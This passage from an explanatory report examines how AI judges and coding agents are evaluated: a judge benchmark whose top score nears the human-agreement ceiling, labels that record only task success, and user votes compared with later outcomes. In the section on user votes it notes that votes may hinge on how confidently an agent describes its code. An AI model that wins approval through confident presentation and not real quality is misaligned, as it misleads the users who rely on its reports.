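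The number a judge's score is compared with also matters. Chang and colleagues tested 25 models on 1,000 pairs of conversations, and the best, Claude Opus 5, chose the conversation that was meant to be better in 85.1% of them. But in the sample that people checked, the human majority chose that conversation only 84.6% of the time, even after the researchers had removed pairs on which two other models disagreed with the intended answer. A judge that always agreed with the human majority would therefore score about 85%. A higher score might mean that a judge was better at guessing how the researchers had made the pairs, rather than closer to people's views.

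The models in this test scored each conversation separately. Many of the weaker models failed because they gave both conversations the same score, which people also do when they have only a few ratings to choose from.

A model can read a thousand records overnight, which solves the problem of reading time, but it doesn't provide the missing information about what happens later. If people checked the model only on whether tasks succeeded, the comparison doesn't measure how well it predicts that a program will be hard to maintain. One method that Wang and colleagues tested also asked the model about side effects, but the researchers used only its answer about success, because people had labelled only success.

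### Do users' votes predict what happens later?

A company can also ask the people who use an agent to choose between two pieces of work. Chatbot Arena made this format popular by showing users two anonymous answers to their own question and letting them vote. Users know what they wanted, and the votes cost the company little. But a user usually votes when she receives the work. If she can't read the code, her vote may depend mostly on whether the program runs and how confidently the agent describes it.

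No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare users' votes on coding or computer-use agents with later outcomes, such as whether a team kept the code or reverted it. Researchers have compared model judges with people's preferences many times, but those comparisons don't show whether the people's votes were right. The closest evidence comes from research on chatbots, where people's ratings of advice often changed after they acted on it or checked it.

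Records of which code was kept or reverted would usefully supplement votes, but they are also an imperfect measure. A team may keep bad code for years because nobody has time to replace it, or remove good code because its plans changed. Some of the most serious effects, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, wouldn't appear in these records.
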